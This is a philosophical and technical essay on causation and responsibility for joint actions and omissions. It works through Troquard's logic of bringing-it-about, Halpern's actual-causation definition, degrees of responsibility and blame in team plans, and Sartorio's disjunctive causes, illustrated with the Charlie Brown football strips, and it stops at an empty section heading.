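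Counting lacks would therefore be a poor way to divide responsibility. Three people who strain at a piano that is too heavy for them each have a help condition that they must have missed. A lone shirker must have missed one too, but someone who shirks along with others need not have. Even if the piano was too heavy for three people, the lone shirker still has both lacks, although joining in would have achieved nothing.

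### What it takes for a group to try

The football derivation needed only individual attempts, because the arrows within a pair connect only single members. In the piano example, pairs receive help, so we need to define what it means for a group to try. Troquard defines a group as trying when every member tries, but concedes in a footnote that this is arguably too simple. The rest of the logic would work with any other definition that reduces a group's attempt to facts about its members.

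For one thing, the definition counts too much as group trying, including the case of the two villagers who shot the bear, each unaware of the other. They may also count as having brought about its death together, because if one can help by accident, each arguably made it the case that the bear would die if the other shot at it. Troquard does describe a helper as someone whose goal is that p should hold if the other tries, which would exclude the villagers, but no axiom requires such a goal.

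In an earlier paper, *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of “bringing-it-about”*, he accepts that people can act as a group without knowing that they belong to one. In his example, two scholars start chatting during a conference break and wander into a park. They keep pace with each other, take turns talking and choose a direction without having agreed to go for a walk. But the scholars constantly respond to each other, whereas each villager would have done the same without the other.

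The definition is also too strict in some cases. If nine people pull on a rope and the tenth only pretends to, it implies that the ten did not try to move the load. One might prefer to say that the group tried and one member let the others down.

It is harder to say what each member has to try for. The definition requires Lucy to try to bring it about that Charlie Brown kicks the ball (k), but her part is only to hold it steady. Let h stand for "the ball stays steady". Lucy can try for h without trying for k, and the logic has no principle by which trying for the means implies trying for the end. If Lucy held the ball as carefully as she could and thought about nothing else, she would therefore count as not having tried.

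Schmid's *Plural action* gives some support to the stronger requirement. It defines plural actions as those that need at least two participants pursuing one and the same goal, such as going for a walk together or playing a symphony. If the football practice is a plural action, its goal is presumably the kick, and Lucy has to pursue it.

Alternatively, we could say that a group tries when each member tries to do his or her part. The pair then tries if Lucy tries to hold the ball and Charlie Brown tries to run up and swing his foot at it. For the piano, 1's help condition would be to bring it about that the piano goes up if 2 and 3 each try to lift their corners. This seems fairer when we are looking for missing help or trying that somebody might have to answer for. A hired mover who lifts his corner properly has left nothing undone, even if he does not care whether the piano reaches the second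 floor. But this account requires a list of parts in addition to the network, and it allows a group to try for something that none of its members has in mind. That may be acceptable for a conspiracy in which each person knows only one small task, but it seems wrong for two friends on a football field.

Neither version requires the partners to have any attitude to each other. Schmid (2013), in *Trying to act together*, a chapter on the role of trust in joint action, thinks that the football strips call for such an attitude. Butterfill's lecture notes *Schmid's 'Charlie Brown Phenomenon'* quote the main steps of the argument. Charlie Brown intends to hit the ball, not merely to try, so he must take it that Lucy will hold the ball steady, or at least not believe that she won't. After the first few years of the strip, he has every reason to believe that she won't. The views of joint action that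 Schmid opposes, including Bratman's and Tuomela's, then imply that Charlie Brown is simply unreasonable. Yet people think that Lucy is at fault, not Charlie Brown.

Schmid's explanation is that cooperators normatively expect their partners to cooperate, rather than predicting that they will. He compares this to how people regard their own future actions. Someone who only predicts what he will do tomorrow does not intend it, and someone who only holds himself to a standard is a judge of his conduct but not yet an agent. Intending involves some of both, as does counting on a partner. Schmid adds that treating a partner as someone who will do his part gives him a reason to do it and makes it more likely that he will. *Schmid's 'Charlie Brown Phenomenon'* does not endorse this suggestion, and Lucy's record is not good evidence for it.

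If Schmid is right, Charlie Brown is trying to act together with Lucy, not just to kick a ball that she happens to be holding. The logic can express part of this difference. A_c k means that Charlie Brown tries to kick the ball, while A_c E_{c,l} k means that he tries to bring it about that he and Lucy bring about the kick together. One could define group trying by requiring this nested kind of attempt from every member. The villagers would then no longer count as a group that tried to kill the bear, because neither was trying to do anything with the other.

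The proposal has its own difficulty because, as Schmid himself observes, people who act together are usually thinking about what they are doing and not about each other. Two movers carrying a piano upstairs may only be trying to get it to the landing. The nested formula also cannot express a normative expectation, such as Charlie Brown's confidence that Lucy *ought* to hold the ball, which seems to be why people side with him.

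### From "is equivalent to" to "is due to"

Troquard shows that the pair fails exactly when neither successfully helps the other, and concludes that the failure "is due to the fact" that neither does. He then narrows the cause to one feature that "must be incriminated", namely that Lucy does not bring it about that Charlie Brown kicks the ball if he tries.

That result requires knowing only that Charlie Brown tried and did not kick the ball. By the same argument as for the piano, "he kicks the ball if he tries" is then false, so Lucy did not meet her help condition.

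Neither of the two facts is about Lucy, so it follows that she did not secure the kick whether she pulled the ball away, held it too tight or lost it to a gust of wind. The same is true even of August 1979, when Charlie Brown simply missed. The proof works equally well with anyone else's name, so Linus and the mayor of the town did not secure the kick either. Lucy stands out only because the network has an arrow from her to Charlie Brown. We had already decided that her help was the help that mattered, and from the proof we learn only that it did not succeed.

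The same reasoning applies to Charlie Brown. In the strip of November 1952, which Troquard cites to show that Lucy's help does not always fail out of malice, she holds the ball "real tight". If she was honestly trying to let him kick it, then by the same proof the failed kick implies that Charlie Brown did not meet *his* help condition. In December 1956, she was playing a trick and presumably not trying for the kick at all, so the proof does not show that he failed to meet it. The proof therefore applies to Charlie Brown only when Lucy is honestly trying, which would be absurd if a missing help condition were a fault.

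One could defend the words "due to" by reading them as non-causal. Saying that a candidate lost an election because she got fewer votes than her opponent correctly explains what her losing consists in, though it doesn't explain why she got fewer votes. In the same way, the pair's not having brought about the kick may consist in neither partner's having successfully helped the other. This is probably the best reading of the step, and it fits a definition meant to explain what groups do in terms of what their members do.

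On this reading, breaking the failure down into missing help and missing trying is most informative when the outcome still occurs. When Linus takes over the ball from Lucy, k is true, but we can't infer anything about Lucy from the fact that Charlie Brown tried and succeeded. She had walked off, so she neither secured the kick nor tried to, and that is why she and Charlie Brown did not bring it about together.

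When nobody kicks the ball, by contrast, the missing help follows from the failure and can hardly explain it. Troquard takes the explanation from the comic strips, where Lucy usually pulls the ball away at the last moment, but the formula does not include this action. Showing that it caused the failure would require showing that Charlie Brown would have kicked the ball if she had left it alone, which the logic cannot express. Sergot briefly describes a counterfactual sense of "bringing about", in which an agent brings about an outcome if it occurs but would not have occurred had the agent acted differently. He leaves the details for later work because they are technically harder.

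## When one partner omits: is the omission the cause?

We can use the *but-for test* to find out whether Lucy's omission caused the failure. Under this test, an omission is a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened had the agent acted and everyone else done what they actually did.

Courts use the same test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about employment discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a court applies the test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. He called this a sweeping standard and added that events often have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, each error may be a but-for cause of the collision.

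The but-for test can also miss causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses an example from the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw fails the test, yet most people would call it a cause.

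### Halpern's definition, condition by condition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler than either. It describes a situation with a *causal model* M, which consists of variables and equations. For the bottle, the variables record whether each child throws, whether each rock hits and whether the bottle shatters. The equations express how some variables depend on others. For instance, Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. A *context* u covers whatever the equations leave unexplained, such as why the children throw. Together, M and u fix the value of every variable.

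We write (M, u) ⊨ φ for "φ is true in M, given u", and [X ← x′]φ for "φ would be true if something from outside set X to x′". Setting a variable from outside overrides its own equation and leaves the other equations in place. The facts X = x are then an *actual cause* of an outcome φ if they meet three conditions:

- *AC1:* (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both the cause and the outcome actually occur.
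- *AC2:* There are a set of variables W, with actual values w, and other values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. If we change X and hold W at its actual values, the outcome does not occur.
- *AC3:* No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would have caused it too.

In the bottle example, X is Suzy's throw and W is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws, and holding other actual facts fixed does not change that.

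When X is a single fact and W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. So every but-for cause is an actual cause, and the rest of the definition only adds more causes.

### One task left undone

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, apply the definition to plans that assign tasks to agents and put the tasks in order. Their simplest example has two tasks. T1 is 1 if somebody performs the first task and 0 otherwise, T2 does the same for the second task, and Fin is 1 if the team completes the plan:

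Fin = T1 ∧ T2

Suppose that agent 1 does its task and agent 2 does not, as when Charlie Brown runs up and Lucy does not hold the ball. Then T1 = 1, T2 = 0 and Fin = 0. The omission T2 = 0 is a cause of the failure:

- AC1 holds because agent 2 did not do its task and the plan failed.
- AC2 holds with W empty. If we set T2 to 1, T1 is still 1, so Fin becomes 1.
- AC3 holds because a single fact has no smaller part that could be a cause.

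It is also the only cause. Changing T1 would not have saved the plan, and AC3 rules out adding T1 to a cause that is complete without it. (If neither agent acts, the two omissions form a cause only together, which raises difficulties of its own.)

We did not have to hold any variable fixed here, and Alechina and colleagues show that this is true of all their team plans. The equations of these plans contain no "not", so switching a variable from 0 to 1 can never turn success into failure. If we imagine agents doing tasks that they omitted, any variable that was already 1 stays at 1 without being held there, and holding a variable at 0 could only hinder success. A cause of failure in a team plan is therefore a set of omissions where doing all the omitted tasks would have made the plan succeed, but doing only some of them would not.

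### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A fact is either a cause or not, but we may want to say that some causes matter less than others. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of an election with eleven voters. If the result is six to five, each of the six votes for the winner made a difference, but if the winner gets all eleven, no single vote did.

Their *degree of responsibility* measures how far an outcome is from depending on one particular fact. In Alechina and colleagues' version, it is 1/k. To find k, we take each cause that contains the fact and add the number of facts in it to the number of facts we have to hold fixed. The smallest total is k. A fact that belongs to no cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, k is 1, so each of the winner's supporters has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, six voters would have to switch before the winner loses, so each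 supporter has degree 1/6.

If only agent 2 omits its task, its degree of responsibility for the failed plan is 1 and agent 1's is 0. If both agents omit their tasks, each has a degree of 1/2.

All this assumes that we know what happened. For cases where we don't, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility. We work out the degree in every situation that might be the real one, multiply it by the probability of that situation and add up the results:

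degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × (degree of responsibility in M, given u)

Suppose Charlie Brown has had enough and stays at home. He thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that Lucy is out on the field holding the ball. If she is, his is the only omission and his degree of responsibility is 1. If she isn't, both have omitted their parts and his degree is 1/2. His degree of blame is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

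In general, if Charlie Brown gives probability p to Lucy's acting, his degree of blame is (1 + p)/2. After twenty-odd years of her pulling the ball away, he might put p at 0.02. His degree of blame would still be 0.51, which seems high for someone who expects to fall if he tries to kick.

We also have to decide whose probabilities to use. Chockler and Halpern start from what the agent believed before acting, but note that a court may be more interested in what the agent should have believed. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs, but high relative to the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. Alechina and colleagues instead use the probabilities of an outside observer.

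A person's degree of responsibility can differ widely from their degree of blame. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have degree 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

"Responsibility" and "blame" don't have their everyday meanings here. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter for moral responsibility. A degree of blame of 0.9 doesn't show that Charlie Brown had an obligation to anyone to turn up.

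### A possible helper

Now suppose that Linus is standing next to Lucy and could hold the ball if she doesn't. Let H stand for his stepping in. The plan succeeds if Charlie Brown runs up and at least one of the other two holds the ball:

Fin = T1 ∧ (T2 ∨ H)

Charlie Brown runs up, but neither Lucy nor Linus holds the ball, so T1 = 1, T2 = 0 and H = 0. Changing either T2 or H to 1 would be enough for the plan to succeed, so both omissions pass the but-for test, and each is a cause by itself, with degree of responsibility 1. If other children within reach of the ball also fail to hold it, their omissions are causes with degree 1 too, and Lucy's degree stays 1 however many of them there are.

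The equation treats T2 and H in exactly the same way, so the definition does not support the many people who would say that Lucy was the cause and Linus was only standing there. Lucy differs from Linus because holding the ball was her part, but the equation doesn't include this. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already conceded that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and added assumptions about what is normal. Whether an omission has to go against some expectation to count as a cause is a separate question.

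The pattern is common in teams of AI agents. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) computed these degrees for language models that solved school mathematics problems together. Three models worked on each problem, and another, the aggregator, had a duty to combine their answers correctly. They planted errors and examined the runs that went wrong. In 138 of 145 failures, the model that made the error and the aggregator were both causes. Unlike Linus, the aggregator had a duty, but in both cases a partner who did not make the original mistake could have prevented the failure.

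Du and Chen point out that the degrees "need not sum to one", because they are not shares. Lucy's and Linus's add up to 2, those of the six decisive voters add up to 6, and those of the eleven unanimous voters add up to 11/6. Each degree measures how much else would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on one fact, so a high degree for Lucy does not lower Linus's. The degrees do add up to 1 for Fin = T1 ∧ T2, whether one agent omits its task or both do, because the only cause of failure in a plan without substitutes is all the omissions together.

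To treat each member's blame as a share of the group's, we have to require that the shares add up to the total. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) calls this requirement Efficiency and adds two more axioms. One is that an agent's blame must not depend on its name. The other is that if an agent contributes more to the blameworthiness of every group in one case than in another, it must not get less blame in the first case. Only the *Shapley value* from game theory satisfies all three axioms. It averages what each agent adds to the group's blameworthiness over every possible order in which the members could join.

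If we leave out the costs and uncertainties that Friedenberg and Halpern also consider, Lucy and Linus each get 1/2 of the blame. With nine possible helpers instead of one, Lucy gets 1/10. But it is hard to see why she should be less to blame because more children were watching.

The law does not always divide liability into shares either. When defendants are jointly and severally liable, the injured party can recover the full damages from any one of them, who must then try to get contributions from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think this rule reflects considerations other than blameworthiness. It at least protects the victim when one defendant cannot pay.

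### Cables before the road surface

In these examples, each partner could act regardless of what the others did. But often one task has to come before another. In Alechina and colleagues' main example, agent 1 is to lay cables for traffic signals and agent 2 is to surface the road. The cables run under the surface, so agent 1 has to act first.

For every task t and the agent a who is supposed to do it, the model has three variables:

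- en(t): t is *enabled*, meaning that everything it requires is in place.
- in_a(t): agent a *intends* to do t.
- pf(t): agent a *performs* t.

An agent a performs a task t exactly when the task is enabled and the agent intends to do it (pf(t) = en(t) ∧ in_a(t)). When assigning responsibility, Alechina and colleagues consider only causes that consist of missing intentions.

Suppose agent 1 lays the cables but the road stays unsurfaced. Surfacing requires nothing else in this plan, so agent 2 could have done it. The equation then implies that agent 2 did not intend to surface the road, and agent 2's degrees of responsibility and blame are both 1.

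Now add an earlier task, say digging a trench for the cables, and assign it to agent 2 as well. Agent 2 neither digs the trench nor surfaces the road, and agent 1 lays no cables. Without a trench, agent 1 could not have laid them, and we can't observe whether it was willing to. There are two possibilities:

| | Agent 1's degree of responsibility | Agent 2's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
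| **Agent 1 was willing** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 was unwilling** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the first row, the cause consists of agent 2's two missing intentions. In the second, the cause also includes agent 1's missing intention, and each agent's degree of responsibility is its share of the three. If q is the probability that agent 1 was unwilling, its degree of blame is q/3. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence against it. Without such evidence, q is zero and agent 1 has no blame.

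The second row may seem unfair, because an agent that could not have acted has not omitted anything, yet an unwilling agent 1 still gets 1/3. It gets 1/3 because the road would have remained unfinished even if agent 2 had done all its work. The degree therefore depends on what agent 1 would have done, which may be very hard to find out in practice.

The model distinguishes not intending from being unable only when the agent is unable because something the task requires is missing. Alechina and colleagues say that they leave out the agents' capabilities and assume that agents can do their assigned tasks. Under the equation, anyone who intends to do an enabled task performs it, so we would have to conclude from Charlie Brown's miss in August 1979 that he did not intend to kick the ball. To represent a miss by someone who did intend to kick it, we would need another variable for whether an attempt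 succeeds.

Surfacing the road too early causes a different problem, because the cables can no longer go in once the surface is on. The model has a variable for whether this happens, but an agent controls only the variables for its own intentions. If agent 1 was ready to lay the cables and agent 2 did its own task too soon, neither agent lacked an intention, so both have degree 0. Yet agent 2 ruined the job. Looking only for missing intentions works for omissions, but it misses harm done by acting at the wrong time.

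### Large teams

The but-for test is easy to apply to one omission, even in a large plan, because we only have to change one variable and work through the equations again. Degrees of responsibility can be much harder to find, depending on whether the plan contains substitutes, which are different ways of providing what a task requires.

Alechina and colleagues prove that when there are no substitutes, a computer can find both degrees in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the plan. If the team left forty tasks undone because nobody intended to do them, the forty missing intentions together form one cause, and each has degree 1/40. Most planning programs add only one task for each thing the plan requires, so many of their plans should be close to the case without substitutes.

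Substitutes make a team more reliable, but they also make it harder to determine who was responsible for a failure. A computer can still quickly find one cause of the failure or check a proposed cause. But deciding whether a particular omission belongs to any cause is NP-complete, as is deciding whether an agent's degree reaches a given level, so no known method solves either problem quickly in every case. Thirty omissions can be combined in more than a billion ways. An investigator of a large failure may therefore be able to name some omissions that together caused it, but not to rule out that somebody else's omission was part of another cause.

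### When the omission is a cause, and when it is the only one

One partner's omission passes the but-for test if three things are true:

1. The others did their parts, or would have done them if this partner had acted.
2. This partner could have acted.
3. Together with the others' parts, that would have been enough.

The words "would have" in the first condition matter when tasks have an order. Suppose agent 2 is willing to surface roads but refuses to dig, and agent 1 is waiting to lay the cables. If we held fixed everything agent 1 actually did, a trench would make no difference, because agent 1 still wouldn't have laid the cables. In the model we hold agent 1's intention fixed instead. Agent 1 would have laid the cables if there had been a trench, so agent 2's refusal to dig was a cause of the failure.

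In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) turn a causal model into a game in which the agents move in the order that the equations require. They prove that a group's conduct is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, provided that everyone else acted as the equations prescribe. The strategy need not have worked if the others had acted differently.

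Kerkhove and colleagues give the example of a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that can brake. When the detector signals an obstacle on the road, the assistant brakes in time. Suppose the detector sends no signal, so neither the assistant nor the driver brakes and the car crashes. By their equations, the missing signal is a but-for cause of the crash, because the assistant would have responded to it. The assistant's and the driver's failures to brake are also but-for causes, because either of them could have stopped the car. But the assistant "could" have braked only in the sense that braking is one of its options in the game. Without a signal, nothing in its design would have triggered the brakes. Whether an agent meets the second condition therefore depends on which options we include in the model.

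In Lucy's case, only the third condition is doubtful. Given Charlie Brown's miss in 1979, we can't be sure that he would have kicked the ball in 1956 if she had held it. We assume that he would when we write the equation Fin = T1 ∧ T2.

Even if all three conditions hold, the omission may not be the only cause. It is the only cause if they hold and nobody else, alone or with others, could have saved the joint action without this partner. If Lucy and Charlie Brown are alone on the field and he is certain to hit a ball that stays put, her omission is *the* cause of the failure. If Linus is within reach of the ball, her omission is one of two causes.

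## When both partners omit: is either omission a cause?

Suppose Lucy leaves the ball in the cupboard on the afternoon that Charlie Brown decides to stay in bed. If she had brought the ball out and held it, nobody would have come to kick it, and if he had run up, there would have been no ball. So neither omission passes the but-for test, although each would have passed it if the other partner had acted. This is a *double omission*, in which success needed both partners and neither acted. Each can say that acting would have been useless, but it would have been useless only because the other also did nothing.

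With so little at stake, it is tempting to let both of them off. Philosophers usually discuss double omissions in which people get hurt.

### Two workers and two buttons

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes a case she calls *Two Buttons*. There is a leak at a chemical plant, and the chemical will explode unless somebody seals the room with the leak. To seal it, two workers in different rooms, whom we can call Alice and Bob, have to press buttons A and B at the same moment, two seconds from now. Both are in charge of preventing accidents and know what they are supposed to do, but they have no time to contact each other. Each independently decides to go on reading a magazine, and the chemical explodes.

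In a variant we can call *One Stuck*, Alice again keeps reading, and the other room is empty. A safety mechanism is supposed to press button B automatically, but B gets stuck, and the chemical explodes.

Many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if something they did or failed to do caused it. Sartorio uses the two cases to argue against this principle. With Alice in the leading role, the argument has six steps:

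1. Alice is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons.
2. Her failure to press A did not cause the explosion in One Stuck.
3. If her failure did not cause the explosion in One Stuck, it did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons.
4. So her failure did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons (from 2 and 3).
5. Nothing else that Alice did or failed to do caused the explosion in Two Buttons.
6. So a person can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it (from 1, 4 and 5).

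Sartorio takes step 5 to be obvious. Strictly speaking, Alice also failed to cast a spell that would have stopped the explosion, but so did everybody else, so this can't be why *she* is responsible. Sartorio also grants that omissions can be causes. If they couldn't, any case in which someone is responsible for the consequences of an omission would be enough to prove the conclusion. The dispute is therefore about the first three steps.

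*Alice is responsible in Two Buttons.* Suppose she isn't, on the grounds that Bob didn't press his button. Then Bob isn't responsible either, because Alice didn't press hers. Each worker's wrongdoing would excuse the other's, although the chemical exploded because both did wrong. Sartorio finds this unacceptable and thinks the two share responsibility, as members of a gang do for a robbery.

Luck can sometimes relieve a wrongdoer of responsibility. If a man shoots at his enemy, but the wind deflects the bullet and lightning kills the enemy at that moment, the man is responsible for trying to kill him but not for the death. Sartorio thinks that Alice is similarly lucky when button B gets stuck, but not when Bob prefers his magazine. One might suggest that in Two Buttons the pair is responsible although neither member is. Sartorio replies that philosophers who believe in such cases have in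 mind people with individual excuses, such as having grown up in a society that treats some injustice as natural, whereas Alice and Bob have no excuse.

*Alice's failure to press A is not a cause in One Stuck.* Pressing A would not have prevented the explosion, because B was stuck. We could call her failure a cause only on the ground that the explosion would not have happened if she had pressed A *and* B had worked. By the same reasoning, a doctor's failure to operate on an inoperable tumour would be a cause of the patient's death, because the patient would have lived if the doctor had operated and the tumour had been operable.

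Sartorio argues that this reasoning would make any omission a cause of anything that happened afterwards. One day she goes to work in Wisconsin without an umbrella, and the next day a friend's plant dies in Argentina. The plant would have lived if she had carried an umbrella and a man called Larry had been disposed to respond by flying to Argentina and watering it. So her not carrying an umbrella would be a cause of the plant's death, and we could invent someone like Larry to connect any other omission with any later event.

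*The two cases are causally alike.* When two rocks hit a window at the same moment, whether the first rock broke the window doesn't depend on whether a person or a catapult threw the second. Sartorio argues that, in the same way, what Alice caused depends on the fact that B stayed up, but not on whether it stayed up because of Bob or because of a fault.

Sartorio points out that the main families of theories about causation support this step. In its simplest form, a regularity theory counts something as a cause if it was sufficient for the effect, given the circumstances and the laws of nature. Alice's failure was sufficient in both cases. A simple counterfactual theory uses the but-for test, which Alice's failure does not pass in either case. But because the regularity theory counts her failure as a cause in One Stuck, a regularity theorist who accepts step 3 will reject step 2.

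### The failure to clap

If neither worker's failure caused the explosion, it is unclear what did. The leak was a cause, but the buttons surely contributed too.

Sartorio's answer starts from a case in which only one person fails to act. At the end of a wonderful concert, a member of the audience sits completely still, and Jim concludes that she is rude. Her failure to clap caused his belief. Clapping takes two hands, so he would have thought her just as rude if she had moved either hand alone. Her failure to move both made the difference.

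Write F(A) for Alice's failure to press A and F(B) for Bob's failure to press B. We can combine the two in two ways:

- F(A) ∧ F(B): neither worker pressed.
- F(A ∧ B), which is equivalent to F(A) ∨ F(B): the workers did not both press, so at least one of them failed to.

In these circumstances, the explosion happens exactly when F(A ∧ B) is true. It also happens when only one worker presses, in which case F(A) ∧ F(B) is false. Sartorio concludes that F(A ∧ B) is the cause. This is a *disjunctive cause*, of the form "this one or that one did not act", and it can be a cause although neither omission alone is one.

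Alice's failure guarantees a cause of the explosion without being a cause itself. This may seem odd, but Sartorio offers a parallel. Suzy has just learned that people are mortal and realizes that Grandpa will die some day, so she cries. Unknown to her, Grandpa has just died of a heart attack. His death guarantees that he was mortal, and his mortality made her cry, but his death did not.

Sartorio connects the disjunctive cause with Alice by replacing the principle that responsibility requires causing. On the new principle, if people are responsible for an outcome, it is because they are responsible for something that caused it, which need not be their own act or omission. Alice is responsible for the fact that the workers did not both press, and this fact caused the explosion. In One Stuck, the corresponding fact about the buttons also caused the explosion, but Alice isn't responsible for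 it.

It is hard to say why Alice isn't responsible in the case of mechanical failure. Sartorio writes only that the failure "somehow" seems to take her responsibility away, and that explaining it would require a study of moral luck. In Two Buttons, we hold Alice responsible for the disjunctive fact because it depended only on people's wrongdoing, and we hold her responsible for the explosion for the same reason. So we have to know who is responsible before we bring in the disjunctive cause. We can then use that cause to explain how their responsibility extends to the outcome.

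The idea extends to larger groups. Sartorio imagines an election with a hundred voters, in which the bad candidate gets thirty votes, the good candidate gets twenty, and fifty people who would have voted for the good candidate stay at home. No single abstention made a difference. But the good candidate would have won with eleven more votes, so the fact that fewer than eleven of the fifty voted was a cause of the result, and perhaps each abstainer is responsible for that fact. The parallel with the buttons is incomplete, because Alice's failure alone ensured that the workers did not both press, whereas it took forty abstentions to keep the good candidate from getting eleven more votes.

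### Lazy and Sharky

Sartorio's later article *A good cause* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023) shows that the puzzle also arises when one of the two people acts. Lazy, a strong swimmer, sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. At the same time Sharky, who doesn't know about Lazy, releases sharks into the water, hoping to prevent rescues. The child drowns. If Lazy had jumped in, the sharks would have attacked him and the child would still have drowned. But nobody jumped in, so the sharks prevented nothing and releasing them made no difference.

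Lazy and Sharky would each have contributed to the child's death if the other had behaved decently, but since neither did, neither individually caused it. Sartorio again proposes a disjunctive cause: the child died because either Lazy did not attempt a rescue or Sharky released the sharks.

Sartorio has two objections to saying that the two facts jointly caused the death. First, a whole can hardly contribute if none of its parts does. Second, if Lazy's staying ashore and Sharky's releasing the sharks had not both happened, one of them still might have, and the child might still have died.

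The proposal gets some support from the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea that causes should be *proportional* to their effects. A cause should contain enough detail to bring about the effect, and no more. If Suzy breaks a window by throwing a rock while wearing a red hat, the cause is that she threw the rock, not that she threw it while wearing the hat. In Two Buttons, it was enough for the explosion that one worker failed to press. Naming Alice's failure in particular seems to add a superfluous detail, as mentioning the hat does.

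But the same idea also favors disjunctive causes where they seem wrong. When Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's, as in the bottle case, "Suzy or Billy threw a rock" is more proportional than "Suzy threw a rock", because either throw would have been enough. Yet surely only Suzy broke the window. Yablo avoids such results by denying that highly disjunctive events can be causes. Sartorio can't accept this, because it would also rule out omissions, which are highly disjunctive. Not rescuing a child amounts to eating an ice cream on the shore, reading a book, or doing anything else that isn't a rescue.

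Her solution is to look for a disjunctive cause only where there is no individual one. A physical process links Suzy's throw to the broken window, so we don't need a disjunctive cause there. If Lazy had been alone on the beach and there had been no sharks, his swimming out would have started a process that led to the child's survival. That is enough to make his omission a cause, or at least part of the explanation. With Sharky there, no change in one person's behaviour alone would have started a process that saved the child.

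This works only if we can already tell when there is an individual cause. Sartorio concedes that she has nothing new to say about that and defers to the true theory of causation, whatever it is. Someone who thinks that Alice's and Bob's failures are each a cause will therefore see no need to posit a disjunctive cause.

### What causal models imply

Several theorists who use causal models think something like this. Let A be 1 if Alice presses and 0 if she doesn't, and define B the same way for Bob. The room is sealed exactly when A ∧ B is true. In the actual case neither presses, so both variables are 0.

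On Halpern's 2015 definition, which holds variables fixed only at their actual values, the two omissions are a cause only together, and each is part of that cause, as in the team plans. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also lets us hold variables at other values. If we suppose that Bob pressed, the explosion depends on Alice, so her omission is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so is Bob's. The philosopher Enno Fischer gives these verdicts for a legal case with the same structure in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*. He adds that any definition applied to this model must treat the two omissions alike, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

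The 2005 definition therefore conflicts with step 2 of Sartorio's argument. We can write the same equation for One Stuck, with B for the mechanical button, and Alice's failure is then a cause there too. Whether the 2015 definition conflicts with step 2 depends on whether being part of a cause counts as causing. If it does, Alice contributed to the explosion in both cases, and we need another explanation of why she would be responsible in only one. Larry is also a problem, because if we model the umbrella and his disposition as variables, the missing umbrella becomes part of the cause of the plant's death. A sensible modeller would leave Larry out, but the definition does not require this.

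Halpern's joint cause and Sartorio's disjunctive cause are more similar than they look, because both rest on the counterfactual that there would have been no explosion if both workers had pressed. We test the joint cause by imagining that both press, and this is the only situation in which "at least one of them did not press" is false. Sartorio's objection that one of the two facts might have remained doesn't apply to Halpern's test, because there we change both. Her other objection, that a whole can't contribute if none of its parts does, applies only if we deny that Alice's part contributed anything.

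Halpern and Pearl deliberately excluded disjunctive causes from their framework. Günther, in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, adds them, using another of Sartorio's examples. A train is heading for a person tied to the track. Flipper switches it to the left-hand track, and Reconnecter repairs a break in the right-hand one, but the tracks rejoin before they reach the victim. With F for Flipper's act, R for Reconnecter's and D for the death, the equation is

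D = max(F, R)

so the person dies if at least one of F and R is 1. Both are. If we let F and R stand for Alice's and Bob's omissions and D for the explosion, we have Two Buttons.

In the original framework, we can't ask what would happen "if F or R were the case", because there is no single way of setting the variables to make this true. Günther's solution is to check all three ways: F and R both 1, only F, and only R. The conditional is true if D is 1 each time, as it is here. A disjunction then counts as a cause if:

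- both of its parts are actually the case;
- the outcome would not occur if neither were;
- the outcome occurs in all three situations.

Günther also changes the rule that a cause must contain nothing superfluous. If another actual fact would have been enough by itself, we must add it to the disjunction. "F or R" is less specific than "F", so F alone is no longer a cause, and neither is R. When only one of the two people acts, the disjunction fails the first condition, and that person's act is the cause.

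This is what Sartorio wanted for the train, but the definition seems to apply too widely. The same equation describes two rocks that hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. In this simple model, Günther's definition implies that neither throw was a cause of the breakage, and that the cause was the fact that one or the other rock was thrown. Sartorio wants to keep such cases separate from the train case, because a separate process runs from each throw to the window. Günther mentions that disjunctive causes require an event that switches between paths, but his formal definition does not include this requirement.

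### Whittle: the cases are not causally alike

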